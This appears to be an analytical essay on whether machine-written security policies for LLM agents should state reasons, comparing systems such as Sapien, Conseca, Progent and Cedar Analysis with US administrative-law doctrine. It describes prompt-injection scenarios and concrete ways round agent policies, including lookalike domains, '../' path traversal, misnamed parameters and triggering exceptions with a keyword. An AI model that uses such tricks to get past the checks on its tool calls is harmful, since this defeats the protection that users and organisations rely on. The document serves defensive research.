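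Explanations may also help people get around a rule, though a rule that works only while nobody understands it has a more serious flaw. Sapien is unusually open about its rules. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the source code of the condition that failed, which a hijacked agent could study. Tiffany and colleagues allowed for this in their security tests. They gave an adversarial agent the whole policy and the attacker's goal, and had it look for a way through, whenever simpler checks didn't settle whether an attack was possible. Sapien's results therefore don't depend on secrecy, and a sentence of explanation would tell such an attacker very little more.

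Reasons also inform the people affected by a decision. Of everyone who reads an agent's policy, the agent itself needs this information least. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry, with the help of messages that quoted the failed condition. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocks were followed by an allowed call, mostly because the task required the blocked step. In those cases, a better explanation would not have provided another route. The agent also had the generator's rationale throughout, so these figures can't show how much the rationale helped.

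People have a stronger claim to reasons. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote, held that coercion without reasons denies a person's moral agency. Someone whose AI agent follows rules made for her own request is hardly coerced, but an employee whose company restricts her agent, or a customer who can't get a refund, has more to complain about. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues question whether a machine can respect anyone's agency. It may not need to, because the organisation that adopts a machine-written rule can also adopt the reason and answer for both.

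### Reasons as commitments

A reason also commits the person who gives it. Frederick Schauer observed in "Giving Reasons" that a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. An official who refuses a licence for a market stall because it would block the pavement gives everyone grounds to expect the same answer for the next stall that would block it. If the official then approves such a stall, the first applicant can quote the reason back.

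A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the program around it supplies the earlier text. Suppose that on Monday a policy generator stops an agent from sending a contract outside the company because client documents are confidential. On Tuesday a different employee makes a similar request, and the same model writes a new policy. If Monday's reason isn't in the prompt, the new policy may allow what the first one prohibited, even though nobody has overruled that reason.

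Designers could create something like precedent by storing the model's reasons and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. The model might still write a rule that conflicted with an earlier reason. A separate check could look for such conflicts and show them to an administrator, who would decide whether the cases differed enough to justify them.

Storing reasons as precedents has two problems. First, a reason has to be general to constrain later decisions, and generators may not write general reasons. Conseca's sentence about deletion ends with "in this task", so it doesn't constrain the next task. The second problem is security. When Sapien fills a gap in a policy partway through a task, the reason could contain an attacker's words, and storing it as a precedent would carry them into the policies for later tasks. Only reasons that the generator wrote from trusted context should be stored.

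Without a store of this kind, the commitment function fails completely. That is a serious loss for an organisation that wants its agents to treat similar cases alike, but it hardly matters to a single user whose tasks have little in common.

### The danger of looking legitimate

The remaining function of reasons in law is to make people accept a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think AI explanations do this very well, which alarms them. They cite an early study of GPT-4 which found that the model could write coherent explanations for wrong answers. They also cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer system's request when it came with an explanation, even one that gave no real information. A review of several decades of work on explanations found growing interest in making them persuasive, while interest in showing how systems work had levelled off or declined.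 They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, but admit that they have no alternative to offer.

This objection applies at least as strongly to policy generators. Today's models write better than GPT-4 did, and a user approving a policy, unlike a party in court, has no opponent to challenge the reasons. An official's reasons earn acceptance partly because the official can suffer for giving bad ones. A policy generator can't, so the same reasons deserve less acceptance when they come from it.

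However, this is an objection to reassuring people with reasons, and reasons have other uses. Persuasive writing can't affect a program that compares a rule with its stated reason, and it may not sway an engineer who reads the reason to decide what to test.

### Can tests replace reasons?

A simpler objection is that a rule doesn't need a stated reason if people can test it. An engineer can send the enforcer a thousand tool calls, some legitimate and some malicious, and count the mistakes. Neither the test result nor the rule's ability to stop theft depends on whether the stated reason is honest, sound or well written.

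People already rely on many things without asking for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that the public trusts encryption, for example, because mathematicians have proved things about it. US product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by bad designs, however they arrived at those designs. No explanation is needed because the law makes manufacturers responsible for inspection and testing. Tiffany and colleagues take the argument furthest for agents, suggesting on the basis of tests that current models can write policies that give strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies".

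However, their tests needed a lot of information about what each policy was for. AgentDojo and Toolathlon supply criteria for whether an agent has completed each task. To measure security, the researchers also paired each task with an attacker's goal. Toolathlon doesn't include any, so they wrote one or two for each of its tasks. In a task about planning a walking route across a campus, for instance, the attacker wanted to send the student through dangerous construction zones. The researchers also marked which tools each goal would require and judged by hand any cases their automatic checks couldn't settle.

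By the end of this work, people had written down what each policy should allow and some of what it should prevent. The tests based on these criteria are good evidence that Sapien's policies usually protect the user. But a user who asks an agent to plan a walk doesn't write such criteria, so nobody can run the tests on the policy Sapien has just written for that request.

A stated reason can help a tester find a mistake in a rule. The room-booking rule, for example, limited a one-hour meeting to 600 minutes. A tester who has only the rule can check that the enforcer allows a booking of 599 minutes and blocks one of 601. Both tests pass, so the tester doesn't find the mistake. The stated reason was that the meeting lasts one hour. A tester who reads it will try a two-hour booking and find the mistake when the enforcer allows it.

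A defender of testing can fairly reply that the tester didn't need the reason, because the request already gave the time of the meeting. The request is also the safer source, since a generator that misinterpreted it might produce a wrong rule and a wrong reason that match each other. If the generator had treated the review as a ten-hour workshop and given that as its reason, the rule would have passed any test based on that reason. When the request makes its purpose clear, testers should work from the request. The reason then mainly shows them how the generator interpreted it.

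Requests leave out a lot. Someone who asks an agent to raise a rent payment is unlikely to add that the money should still go to the landlord. One of the policies that failed Sapien's AgentDojo tests specified which payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient. A tester could confirm that the condition on the payment worked without noticing anything wrong. A stated reason such as "the user wants to change only the amount" would have made changing the recipient an obvious test.

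Some mistakes are easier to find through other checks than by reading a policy's reasons. Another of Sapien's policies put a condition on a misnamed parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues point out that comparing the policy with the tool's documentation would catch this. In another case, a policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Any reason for that condition would have looked fine, so the problem could only be found by running the policy or looking in the database.

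Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a sensible way to choose among proofs, statistics and explanations. Proofs suit problems that people can specify completely. Statistics suit cases where people can define a bad outcome exactly and can tolerate waiting for some to happen. Explanations suit problems with unclear goals or unreliable inputs. Agent policies raise all three kinds of problem. When Progent's solver proves that a new policy allows nothing the old one forbade, a written explanation adds nothing to the proof. But an explanation can help people judge whether the policy captures what the user meant, because that problem isn't completely specified.

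Statistics are also of little use for judging a single policy. Sapien's overall results help a company decide whether to install it, but a user can't tell from them whether today's policy contains a gap that an attacker could use.

### The cost of giving reasons, and who gets excused

Explanations take time that the decision-maker could spend on something else. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of doctors, who might make fewer mistakes if they explained every diagnosis to a colleague but would see fewer patients. Hospitals therefore require explanations from new doctors but not from experienced ones.

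Writing a justification takes a machine little time. Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to generate a policy for a Toolathlon task, compared with 28 seconds for the plain list of tools. Tiffany and colleagues attribute the difference to the more complicated policies and the second model call that reviews them, so a sentence of explanation can account for very little of it.

Requiring reasons is burdensome mainly because someone has to read them. If an agent handles forty requests a day and each request gets a policy with ten rules, the user would have four hundred reasons to read every day. People who approve nearly every permission prompt will not study them. This burden rules out requiring people to read every reason, but it is a much weaker objection to requiring the generator to write a reason for each rule and the system to keep it. A log of unread reasons is still useful after an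 accident, as long as nobody counts it as a safeguard in the meantime.

The comparison with doctors suggests that a policy generator with a good record could be excused from justifying its rules. This is reasonable for the kinds of task where someone has measured that record. It is less reasonable once the company replaces the model, because the new model's record may be different.

More surprisingly, nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed one witness and not another, even in a case that may ruin someone's life. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for this exemption. If jurors had to answer to the public, they might choose a popular verdict over a correct one. And if lawyers could challenge a jury's reasoning, trials would drag on and people would lose confidence in the results.

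Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the first justification doesn't apply to AI systems, because they feel no social pressure. That assumption was safer in 2017 than it is now. Developers train many language models on people's ratings of their answers, and this training may favour reasons that people like to hear. That is grounds for distrusting the reasons, but excusing the model from giving any would not remove that bias. The second justification applies to some extent, since a user who had to argue over every rule would never finish a task.

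Juries don't have to give reasons, but they are subject to other protections. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention that jurors have to deliberate with one another, which restrains their judgement. A jury also decides a single case under rules that somebody else wrote. Its exemption therefore doesn't support exempting a generator that works alone and writes rules for thousands of later tasks.

### Which rules need reasons

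Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that people owe an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when there is some cause to suspect one. A strong case on one condition can make up for a weak case on another. Applied to machine-written rules, these conditions make the need for a reason depend largely on how long the rule lasts, whether it adds permissions, and whether anyone can undo the harm it allows.

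The objections to requiring reasons are strongest when a rule expires with the task. The request states most of the rule's purpose, the user will know within minutes whether the agent did the job, and a bad rule won't affect anyone tomorrow. If the only benefit of a reason is that somebody might read it, requiring one is hard to defend here. Keeping the generator's inputs may be more valuable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a person can usually explain a decision when asked about it later, but an AI system can do so only if its designers arranged in advance to store the necessary information. If the request, the trusted context and the model version are saved, an investigator can run the generator again with different inputs and see which ones change the rule.

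The argument that tests make reasons unnecessary fails for lasting rules, because they outlive the requests and incidents that gave rise to them. ActGov's rule about bank balances, for example, may stay in force after everyone has forgotten what it was for. An administrator who doesn't know what the rule was meant to prevent can't determine by testing whether it is still worth having. American law gives interested people a right to petition for a rule's repeal, and the most obvious ground is that the original reason no longer holds. Requiring a sentence or two on both the basis and the purpose of a lasting rule therefore seems well worthwhile.

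If a solver proves that a rule change only narrows an agent's powers, the worst result is a failed task. Such failures can be serious, as Progent's poor results on AgentDyn showed, but they are at least visible. An expansion can do harm that nobody notices, and the model often proposes it after reading text that an attacker could have written. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that company directors may have to explain decisions in advance, even ones that look proper, because directors have opportunities to benefit themselves. A model that has read a stranger's email gives similar grounds for suspicion, so it should give a reason for any expansion it proposes, though that reason alone can't justify approval.

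Relying on statistics means tolerating failures while the data accumulate, so the case for it is weaker when actions can't be reversed. A company can tolerate misfiled calendar entries, but not mistaken wire transfers. Tiffany and colleagues recognise that some requests need human confirmation even when the policy permits them, depending on how reversible the action is and how much risk the user will accept. Sapien can't infer that need from the request alone, so they suggest adding a separate confirmation step. A person confirming a large transfer is one of the few readers with both the time and the motive to examine a reason, so a rule that lets an agent send money should come with one, even if the rule lasts only five minutes.

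## How can a reviewer check that a reason matches its rule?

Requiring a reason for every rule does little good if the reason describes a different rule from the one the enforcer applies. Even an example that researchers picked for publication can have this problem. In Conseca's policy for Alice, who wants her agent to respond to urgent work emails, the rule for `send_email` has three conditions. The policy generator wrote them as regular expressions, a notation for text patterns:

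- Sender: `re.search(r'alice', $1)`
- Recipient: `re.search(r'.*@work\.com', $2)`
- Subject: `re.search(r'.*urgent.*', $3)`

The Python function `re.search` succeeds if the pattern occurs anywhere in the text. In the pattern, `.*` matches any run of characters and `\.` matches a literal full stop. The paper and the slides from Tsai and Bagdasarian's conference talk both omit the closing quotation mark after `com`, presumably by accident, since Python would reject the pattern without it. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) seem to have put a caret near the start of this pattern in an earlier draft, but it would probably make no difference because `.*` matches any beginning.

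The stated reason is that the agent needs to send urgent responses. The sender must be "alice", the recipient must be "one of the users in the email list from work", and the subject must contain "urgent".

Tsai and Bagdasarian also sketch a rule that lets the agent delete files matching `/tmp/.*`, with the reason "only remove temporary files when organizing". On Linux, `/tmp` is the usual folder for temporary files, and two dots in a path mean "go up one folder".

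The table shows what happens to some sample calls if the enforcer applies every pattern with `re.search`, as Conseca's prototype does for emails. In these examples, Bob is on the work list.

| Proposed call | What the reason implies | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Email from `alice` to `bob@work.com`, subject "urgent: server fault" | Allow | Allows |
| The same email from `malice` | Block | Allows |
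| The same email to `temp@work.com`, who isn't on the list | Block | Allows |
| The same email to `eve@work.com.example.net` | Block | Allows |
| The same email to `eve@network.com` | Block | Blocks |
| The same email to `bob`, his username | Allow | Blocks |
| The same email with the subject "URGENT: server fault" | Probably allow | Blocks |
| Delete `/tmp/old.log` | Allow | Allows |
| Delete `/tmp/../home/alice/contract.pdf` | Block | Allows |
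| Delete `/home/alice/tmp/thesis.docx` | Block | Allows |
| Delete `/home/alice/report.tmp` | Allow | Blocks |

The most dangerous email in the table is the one to `eve@work.com.example.net`. Anyone who owns a domain can create an address like this, so a hijacked agent could send Alice's inbox to a stranger under a rule that seems to keep her mail inside the company. This couldn't have happened in Conseca's prototype, whose email tool only moved messages between folders on one machine. The recipient pattern would, however, block the email in the paper's own sample command, which is addressed to a plain username, `bob`.

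Requiring each pattern to match the whole argument would stop `malice`, the `example.net` address and the deletion of the thesis. It wouldn't stop the email to the unlisted colleague, because only a list of names can do that. It also wouldn't protect the contract, because that path does begin with `/tmp/`. The enforcer would have to work out which file the path leads to before checking it.

Better patterns can't fix every mismatch. The reason supports *responses*, but nothing in the rule checks that an email is a response. Alice's rule would let the agent obey the planted email from Tsai and Bagdasarian's trial and forward messages to `employee@work.com`, as long as the subject line contained "urgent". The slides show the same three patterns for a different task, forwarding urgent emails to the engineer on call, with a reason about forwarding, and the same rule can't match both reasons.

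### Allowing too much and allowing too little

A rule matches its stated reason if it allows exactly the tool calls that the reason supports. Calls that the rule allows but the reason doesn't support are *over-permission*, and calls that the reason supports but the rule doesn't allow are *over-restriction*. In the room-booking example, every booking longer than the one-hour review was over-permission. Alice's email rule has both faults, so tightening it to remove the over-permission would leave the over-restriction in place.

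R is exact if an ordinary program enforces the rule, but a reviewer has to work out S by reading a sentence, and two careful readers may disagree about it. One might think that "URGENT" in capitals counts as "urgent", while another might take the lower-case word literally. An email headed "Not urgent: lunch on Friday" satisfies the reason's last sentence, about what the subject must contain, but not its first, about why the agent is sending email.

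A longer reason doesn't necessarily make S clearer. Another rule in Tsai and Bagdasarian's slides allows `rm "$TMPDIR/*"`, which deletes files from the temporary folder. Its three-sentence reason supports deleting temporary files that a backup has created, once the backup is finished, and adds that proper error handling is crucial. The rule doesn't check whether the backup created the files, whether it has finished, or whether errors are handled properly.

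It isn't clear what this rule allows, because the slides don't identify the notation. As a shell pattern, it covers the contents of the temporary folder. As a regular expression, it never matches anything, because it requires letters after the dollar sign, which marks the end of the text. A reviewer therefore has to know which program will read the rule before comparing it with its reason.

### Proofs about two policies

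Progent's solver, which sorts policy updates into narrowings and expansions, can check every possible call at once. Shi and colleagues define the set of calls a policy allows, then reduce the comparison of two policies to a logical formula for each tool:

∀v. Φ_new(v) ⇒ Φ_old(v)

Here v stands for the tool's arguments, and Φ is the condition under which a policy allows the call, namely that at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The solver tests the formula by searching for a counterexample, a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If it proves that none exists, the update is a narrowing. Test cases alone could not prove this, because infinitely many email addresses are possible.

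The proof compares two policies, so it can't show that either is right. If the old policy allowed email to `eve@work.com.example.net`, a new policy that still allows it can count as a narrowing.

Before a solver can check a stated reason against its rule, somebody has to turn the reason into a second policy. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) describe how a solver can compare any two policies. It searches for a request that the first policy allows and the second doesn't (P₁ ∧ ¬P₂), then for one that the second allows and the first doesn't (¬P₁ ∧ P₂). If P₁ is the rule and P₂ is the formal version of the reason, the first search checks whether the rule is over-permissive and the second whether it is over-restrictive. If neither search finds a request, the two policies are equivalent. If both do, the policies are "incomparable",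 as Alice's rule and its reason would be.

This would work well for the recipient condition. A reviewer could replace "one of the users in the email list from work" with the actual addresses, and the solver would find an address that matches the pattern but isn't on the list. That address might be odd, such as `@work.com` with no name in front, but it would still reveal the mistake.

Most reasons are harder to formalise, and Vatsa and colleagues have some evidence of how much a loose description leaves unspecified. A software engineer loosely described 47 access policies for Amazon's cloud in English, 40 of them taken from user forums. GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description, and a solver compared it with the original. In most cases, each of the two policies allowed some requests that the other denied. When the engineer instead described the policies in a strict notation resembling a database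 query, GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases.

A current model would do better than GPT-4, but Vatsa and colleagues attributed the errors to imprecise descriptions, and a better model can't recover a detail that the description omits. The success of the strict notation is also less encouraging than it looks, because the engineer wrote those descriptions with the correct policy in view. A reviewer who formalises a stated reason has no correct policy to copy from.

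Vatsa and colleagues also suggest counting the requests on which two policies disagree to measure how much the policies differ. This count could mislead a security reviewer, because a rule that admits a thousand unlisted colleagues may be less dangerous than one that admits a single outsider.

A solver's proof is also limited to what the formula describes. Suppose a reviewer formalises "temporary files" as "paths that begin with `/tmp/`" and compares this with a deletion rule tightened to require the same prefix. The solver will correctly report that the two are equivalent, but the agent will still be able to delete Alice's contract, because the solver compares only the text of paths and does not model folders. Tool names cause a similar problem. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on the ASB benchmark used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.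 A rule that allowed such a tool could match a sensible reason word for word.

### Finding rules that can't be right

Automated checks can find some mistakes without a second policy to compare against. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two checks that run after a model has translated an administrator's sentence into Cedar. The first compares the draft with the tools' descriptions and rejects references to tools or parameters that don't exist. In the second, a program called Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a formula and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or can never apply.

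In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds only for a customer whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". A customer has only one tier, so the rule never permits a refund. The author meant "or". In another example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

Cedar Analysis doesn't process reasons, but these findings can still show that a permission doesn't fit its reason. If a permission can never apply, R is empty, so the permission can't fit any reason that supports at least one call. If a permission has no limits, it can't fit a reason that rules something out. The reviewer can be certain of both results without interpreting the reason closely.

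Most mismatches are less extreme. A Cedar version of Alice's email rule would pass because it allows some emails and blocks others. The ten-hour room booking would also pass. AWS reports that feeding the findings back to the model makes its translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

Cedar Analysis also examines how rules combine, which a reviewer checking one rule at a time would miss. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule could have a reason that fits it. But in Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission, so gold customers get no refunds under $100, and the reason for the first rule is false in practice. To catch such conflicts, R has to be the set of calls that the whole policy allows.

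The program can also compare a policy before and after a change. AWS gives the example of a discount rule with an exception for limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This widens the permission by narrowing the exception, even though an extra condition looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which got no discount under the old rule, now gets one. Cedar Analysis labels the new policy "more permissive". If the editor's reason for the change had been to tighten control of limited editions, that label alone would show that the reason didn't match the rule.

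### Tests and restatements

A reviewer can also write test cases from the stated reason without looking at the rule. From Alice's reason, the reviewer might write an email to Bob that should go through, and two that shouldn't, one to an unlisted colleague and one to an outsider. The reviewer then runs each email through the enforcer. Hiding the rule is important because someone who has just read `.*@work\.com` will tend to test whether addresses at `work.com` get through, and that test will pass.

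A failed test proves that the rule differs from the tester's reading of the reason, but passing tests prove only that the two agree on the calls tested. The unlisted colleague is an obvious test, so this method would probably find that fault in Alice's rule. It would find the `example.net` address or the path with two dots only if the tester knew those tricks. Security engineers do, and a tester could use a standard collection of awkward addresses and paths for every rule of the same kind. A tester could also have a language model write the cases, as long as the model was given only the reason.

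The enforcer's verdicts are easy to collect and require no judgement from the reviewer. Vatsa and colleagues ran a similar check. They gave GPT-4 lists of 35 to 180 specific requests to allow or deny and asked it to write a policy implementing each list. A solver then checked every request against the resulting policy. All 100 policies were valid code, but on average they handled 83.8% of the requests correctly, so a reviewer who checked only that the code was valid would have missed the errors.

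Another method is to have a second model read the rule without its reason and restate it in plain words. The reviewer then compares the restatement with the reason. This helps people who can't read the code, and it is good at exposing omissions. In AWS's article, for example, a comment above one Cedar rule describes the rule as allowing bulk discounts only for premium customers with sufficient quantity. AWS restates the code itself as giving platinum customers the discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition or seasonal products. A reviewer comparing the two would see that the comment leaves out the exception.

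But a restatement doesn't prove that a reason matches its rule, because the restatement may not match the rule either. A reader of AWS's restatement could conclude that a customer who orders sixty ordinary items and one limited-edition item still gets the discount on the sixty. Under the code, one limited-edition item blocks the discount for the whole order. A second model might also describe Alice's recipient pattern as "the recipient must have a work.com address". That is presumably what the pattern's author intended, but the description hides the pattern's flaw.

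Asking the second model for examples would be safer. A reviewer could request the most surprising calls the rule would allow, then run them through the enforcer. The enforcer's verdict will show whether the model is right about each call. If it is, the reviewer has a definite counterexample and no longer needs to trust the model.

People who write rules in English can make the same mistake as the generator. AWS's guide for administrators recommends "when the email contains @example.com" as a well-written condition, but a faithful translation into code would allow `eve@example.com.example.net`. Because the code would match the sentence, tests and restatements based on the sentence would not reveal the problem unless the reader asked what the administrator wanted to achieve.

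### Reasons that a program can read

Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that future systems could use structured reasons and map them formally to the rules, so that a program could verify the match. They don't give a design, but the generator could fill in a form instead of writing a free-form sentence. For Alice's email, the form might record that the recipient must be on the work list and that the message must be a reply. A program would turn these entries into S, and a solver would compare S with R.

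The check would catch every fault in the recipient pattern if an engineer had correctly defined "belongs to the work list". The engineer needs to do this only once, whereas a generator that writes patterns from scratch can make a new mistake in every policy. The engineer could also define "inside this folder" once, in a way that rejects a path with two dots.

However, if a program can calculate S from the form, it can also produce the rule that way, so the model doesn't need to write the rule separately. Comparing two versions by the same model would catch slips in either one, but not a misreading of the request that appears in both. The main benefit would come from having people review the form, which they can read, and having a program write the code.

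Tsai and Bagdasarian also propose writing the rules themselves in a simpler language than regular expressions, with conditions such as "begins with" and "ends with". This would solve part of the problem. Requiring the recipient to end with `@work.com` would block the `example.net` address but not the unlisted colleague. Requiring a path to begin with `/tmp/` would protect the thesis but not the contract.

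Some parts of a reason can't be written in a form that a program can check. For example, a program can check whether an email is a reply, but not whether the matter is urgent, because that depends on what the email means. A structured reason would have to leave such parts as ordinary sentences and mark them so the reviewer knows the proof doesn't cover them.

### When a model interprets the rule

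Fit is hardest to check when the rule stays in English and a model decides whether each call follows it, as in Google Cloud's semantic governance service. R, the set of calls that the enforcer actually allows, then depends on the model as well as the rule's text, so a reviewer can't check fit just by comparing the rule with the reason. A solver can't calculate R, Cedar Analysis has no formula to examine, and a second model's restatement would show only that model's interpretation of the rule. Testing is the only method above that still works, and its results may not hold for the next version of the model.

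*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models apply written policies. It used 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in areas such as privacy and fraud, with three policies for each. The model had to list exactly the rules that the chatbot had broken. The easiest policies had about 16 rules, and a reader could judge each rule separately. The middle level added exceptions and conditions that changed how other rules applied, which brought the average to about 29 rules. The hardest policies had about 33 rules and used invented terms that the policy itself defined.

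| Model | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model's list was exactly right. OpenAI designed the last model in the table to apply custom policies.

This scoring is harsh, since a single mistake about any of 16 or more rules makes the whole answer wrong. If GPT-5.5's mistakes were independent, its scores would correspond to judging roughly 96% of individual rules correctly on the easiest and middle levels and 94% on the hardest. Much of the drop in the table may therefore come from the policies getting longer. Newer models have come out since the study and would probably score higher.

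The benchmark has no human scores for comparison. Other models determined the correct answers by majority vote, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those answers over 90% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. The tested models judged conversations, whereas an agent's enforcer judges tool calls, which are usually shorter and more definite.

Even so, 96% is a poor figure for a security rule, because ordinary users would hit the remaining 4% only by accident, while an attacker can keep trying until a call gets through. The kinds of mistakes that Zhang and colleagues found would help an attacker. On the easiest policies, models often matched keywords without checking who had said something or whether the speaker had denied it. When a policy had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply one because of a single phrase, despite other evidence that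 it didn't apply. An attacker who knew that a refund limit had an exception for emergencies could mention an emergency to get around the limit. This would be over-permission, and nobody could find it by comparing the rule with its reason.

The study also shows that R can change while the text of the rule stays the same. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering. On a score that gives credit for near misses, the higher setting added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 on those with an invented vocabulary. When the models judged one rule at a time, with the related rules already gathered for them, GPT-5.5's exact score on policies with exceptions rose from 35.3% to 51.5%, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. But on the easiest policies, GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.0% to 47.8%.

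A company that changes a model's reasoning setting to save money may change what its rules allow without editing them. A reviewer can check for this by keeping the test cases written from each reason and rerunning each one several times whenever the model, prompt or settings change.

Giving the model less to interpret also makes sense. An ordinary program can enforce a $75 limit on refunds without error by comparing two numbers, and the reviewer can then check the limit exactly against its reason. The model is needed for conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether an email is a genuine response to the one before it. Dropping those conditions would make the policy easier to check but less safe, since most of the attacks that Sapien's exact rules failed to rule out depended on meaning.

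## How do courts tell a real reason from one supplied afterwards?

Comparing a reason with its rule won't show whether the reason was supplied afterwards, because a reason made up a month later can still match the rule perfectly. American courts have worked on this problem since the 1940s, because they review the decisions of federal agencies, whose lawyers can think of new reasons. Judges can't repeat an official's decision under different conditions to see what caused it, so they limit which reasons an agency may use to defend itself and compare those reasons with the *record*, the material that the decision-maker had at the time.

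### Whose reason it is

In the late 1930s, the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility company, were reorganizing it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC considered their plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the plan they proposed in 1940, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud, but it made the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was only applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

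In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had never established the principle the SEC had relied on, because nothing in earlier cases stopped managers from buying shares merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers offered another argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that the SEC knew from long experience how much power this gave them. The Court thought the SEC might have been entitled to act on that ground. But the SEC hadn't done so, and the Court therefore refused to uphold the order for that reason and sent the case back.

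Courts are less strict with other bodies than with agencies. An appeal court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated. The judges in 1943 were stricter with the SEC because Congress had given the SEC, not the judges, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. If the judges had supplied the reason, they would have been making that decision themselves. A policy generator resembles an agency in that it makes choices a user or company has delegated to it.

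The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result. This time it relied on its own experience of the conflicts of interest that arise when managers buy shares during a reorganization. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947. The new reasons were close to what the lawyers had argued four years earlier, but the commission itself had now adopted them.

### Reasons that come too late

In 1969 the Secretary of Transportation gave final approval to a six-lane highway through Overton Park, a public park in Memphis. Federal law prohibited him from funding it if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he didn't explain why he thought there was none. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced affidavits, sworn statements written for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court dismissed these as after-the-fact reasons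 and told the trial court to review the material the Secretary had in front of him when he made the decision. Since he had made no written findings, the trial court could also require the officials involved to testify.

An agency may still expand on a reason that it gave briefly. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, turned down a group that wanted to open one. In his second letter, he told the applicants that he was "unable to reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor", as quoted in CaseBriefsCo's *Camp v. Pitts*, a summary for law students. An appeal court wanted the trial court to hear new evidence about the bank, but in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) the Supreme Court limited the trial court to the existing record, with affidavits or testimony to explain the Comptroller's reason more fully if necessary. He could therefore say more about why the area didn't need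 another bank, but he couldn't add a new reason, such as that the applicants were dishonest.

The Supreme Court drew this distinction more sharply in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a program that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work there. In September 2017, Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended the program because the Attorney General had concluded that it was illegal. A trial court found this explanation too thin and gave the department ninety days to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then wrote a memo with three reasons: the program was illegal; even if it wasn't, its legality was doubtful enough to justify ending it; and ending it served policy goals, such as sending a message that the government would enforce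 immigration law against everyone.

According to the judges, the department could either explain Duke's original reason more fully or make a new decision, following the proper procedure, for any reasons it liked. Nielsen had chosen to leave Duke's decision in place, so the judges ignored her second and third reasons. Her doubts about legality were related to Duke's reason but different from it, because an agency can choose to tolerate legal doubt but presumably can't choose to tolerate illegality. The judges objected to new reasons given after the decision, even from the head of the department rather than a lawyer arguing its case.

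### Whether the reason is good enough

An agency that promptly gives its own reason can still lose in court if the reason is bad. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the government had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most manufacturers planned to use the seatbelts. Before the requirement took effect, the highway safety agency decided that automatic seatbelts wouldn't protect people well, and it cancelled the whole requirement. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency's reason supported dropping the seatbelt option but not abandoning airbags, which the agency itself had called effective.

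Pierce's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* quotes the test from that case. A decision will normally fail if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. The test is mostly about whether the agency's reasons are adequate, so a sincere agency can fail it. Only the first part, on forbidden factors, depends on what the agency actually relied on.

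Duke made the same mistake as the highway agency. Courts had objected to the work permits and other benefits that came with a program like DACA, but not to the protection from deportation. Her reason might have justified ending the benefits, but she also ended the protection without discussing whether to keep it. The Supreme Court expects an agency to consider an alternative that is already part of the policy it is ending, though not every alternative anyone can imagine.

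Policy generators are prone to this kind of error, as the email ban that ruined the to-do-list task showed. The danger of a data leak is a reason to restrict who receives the email, but it doesn't justify a total ban when the tool lets the policy limit the recipients.

### A good reason that wasn't the real one

None of these tests would catch an official who decides first, then finds a good reason and publishes it with the decision. Courts treat a reason as timely if it is given with the decision, even if the official didn't rely on it when deciding. Conseca's reasons would therefore pass too, although the model writes each one after the rule it explains.

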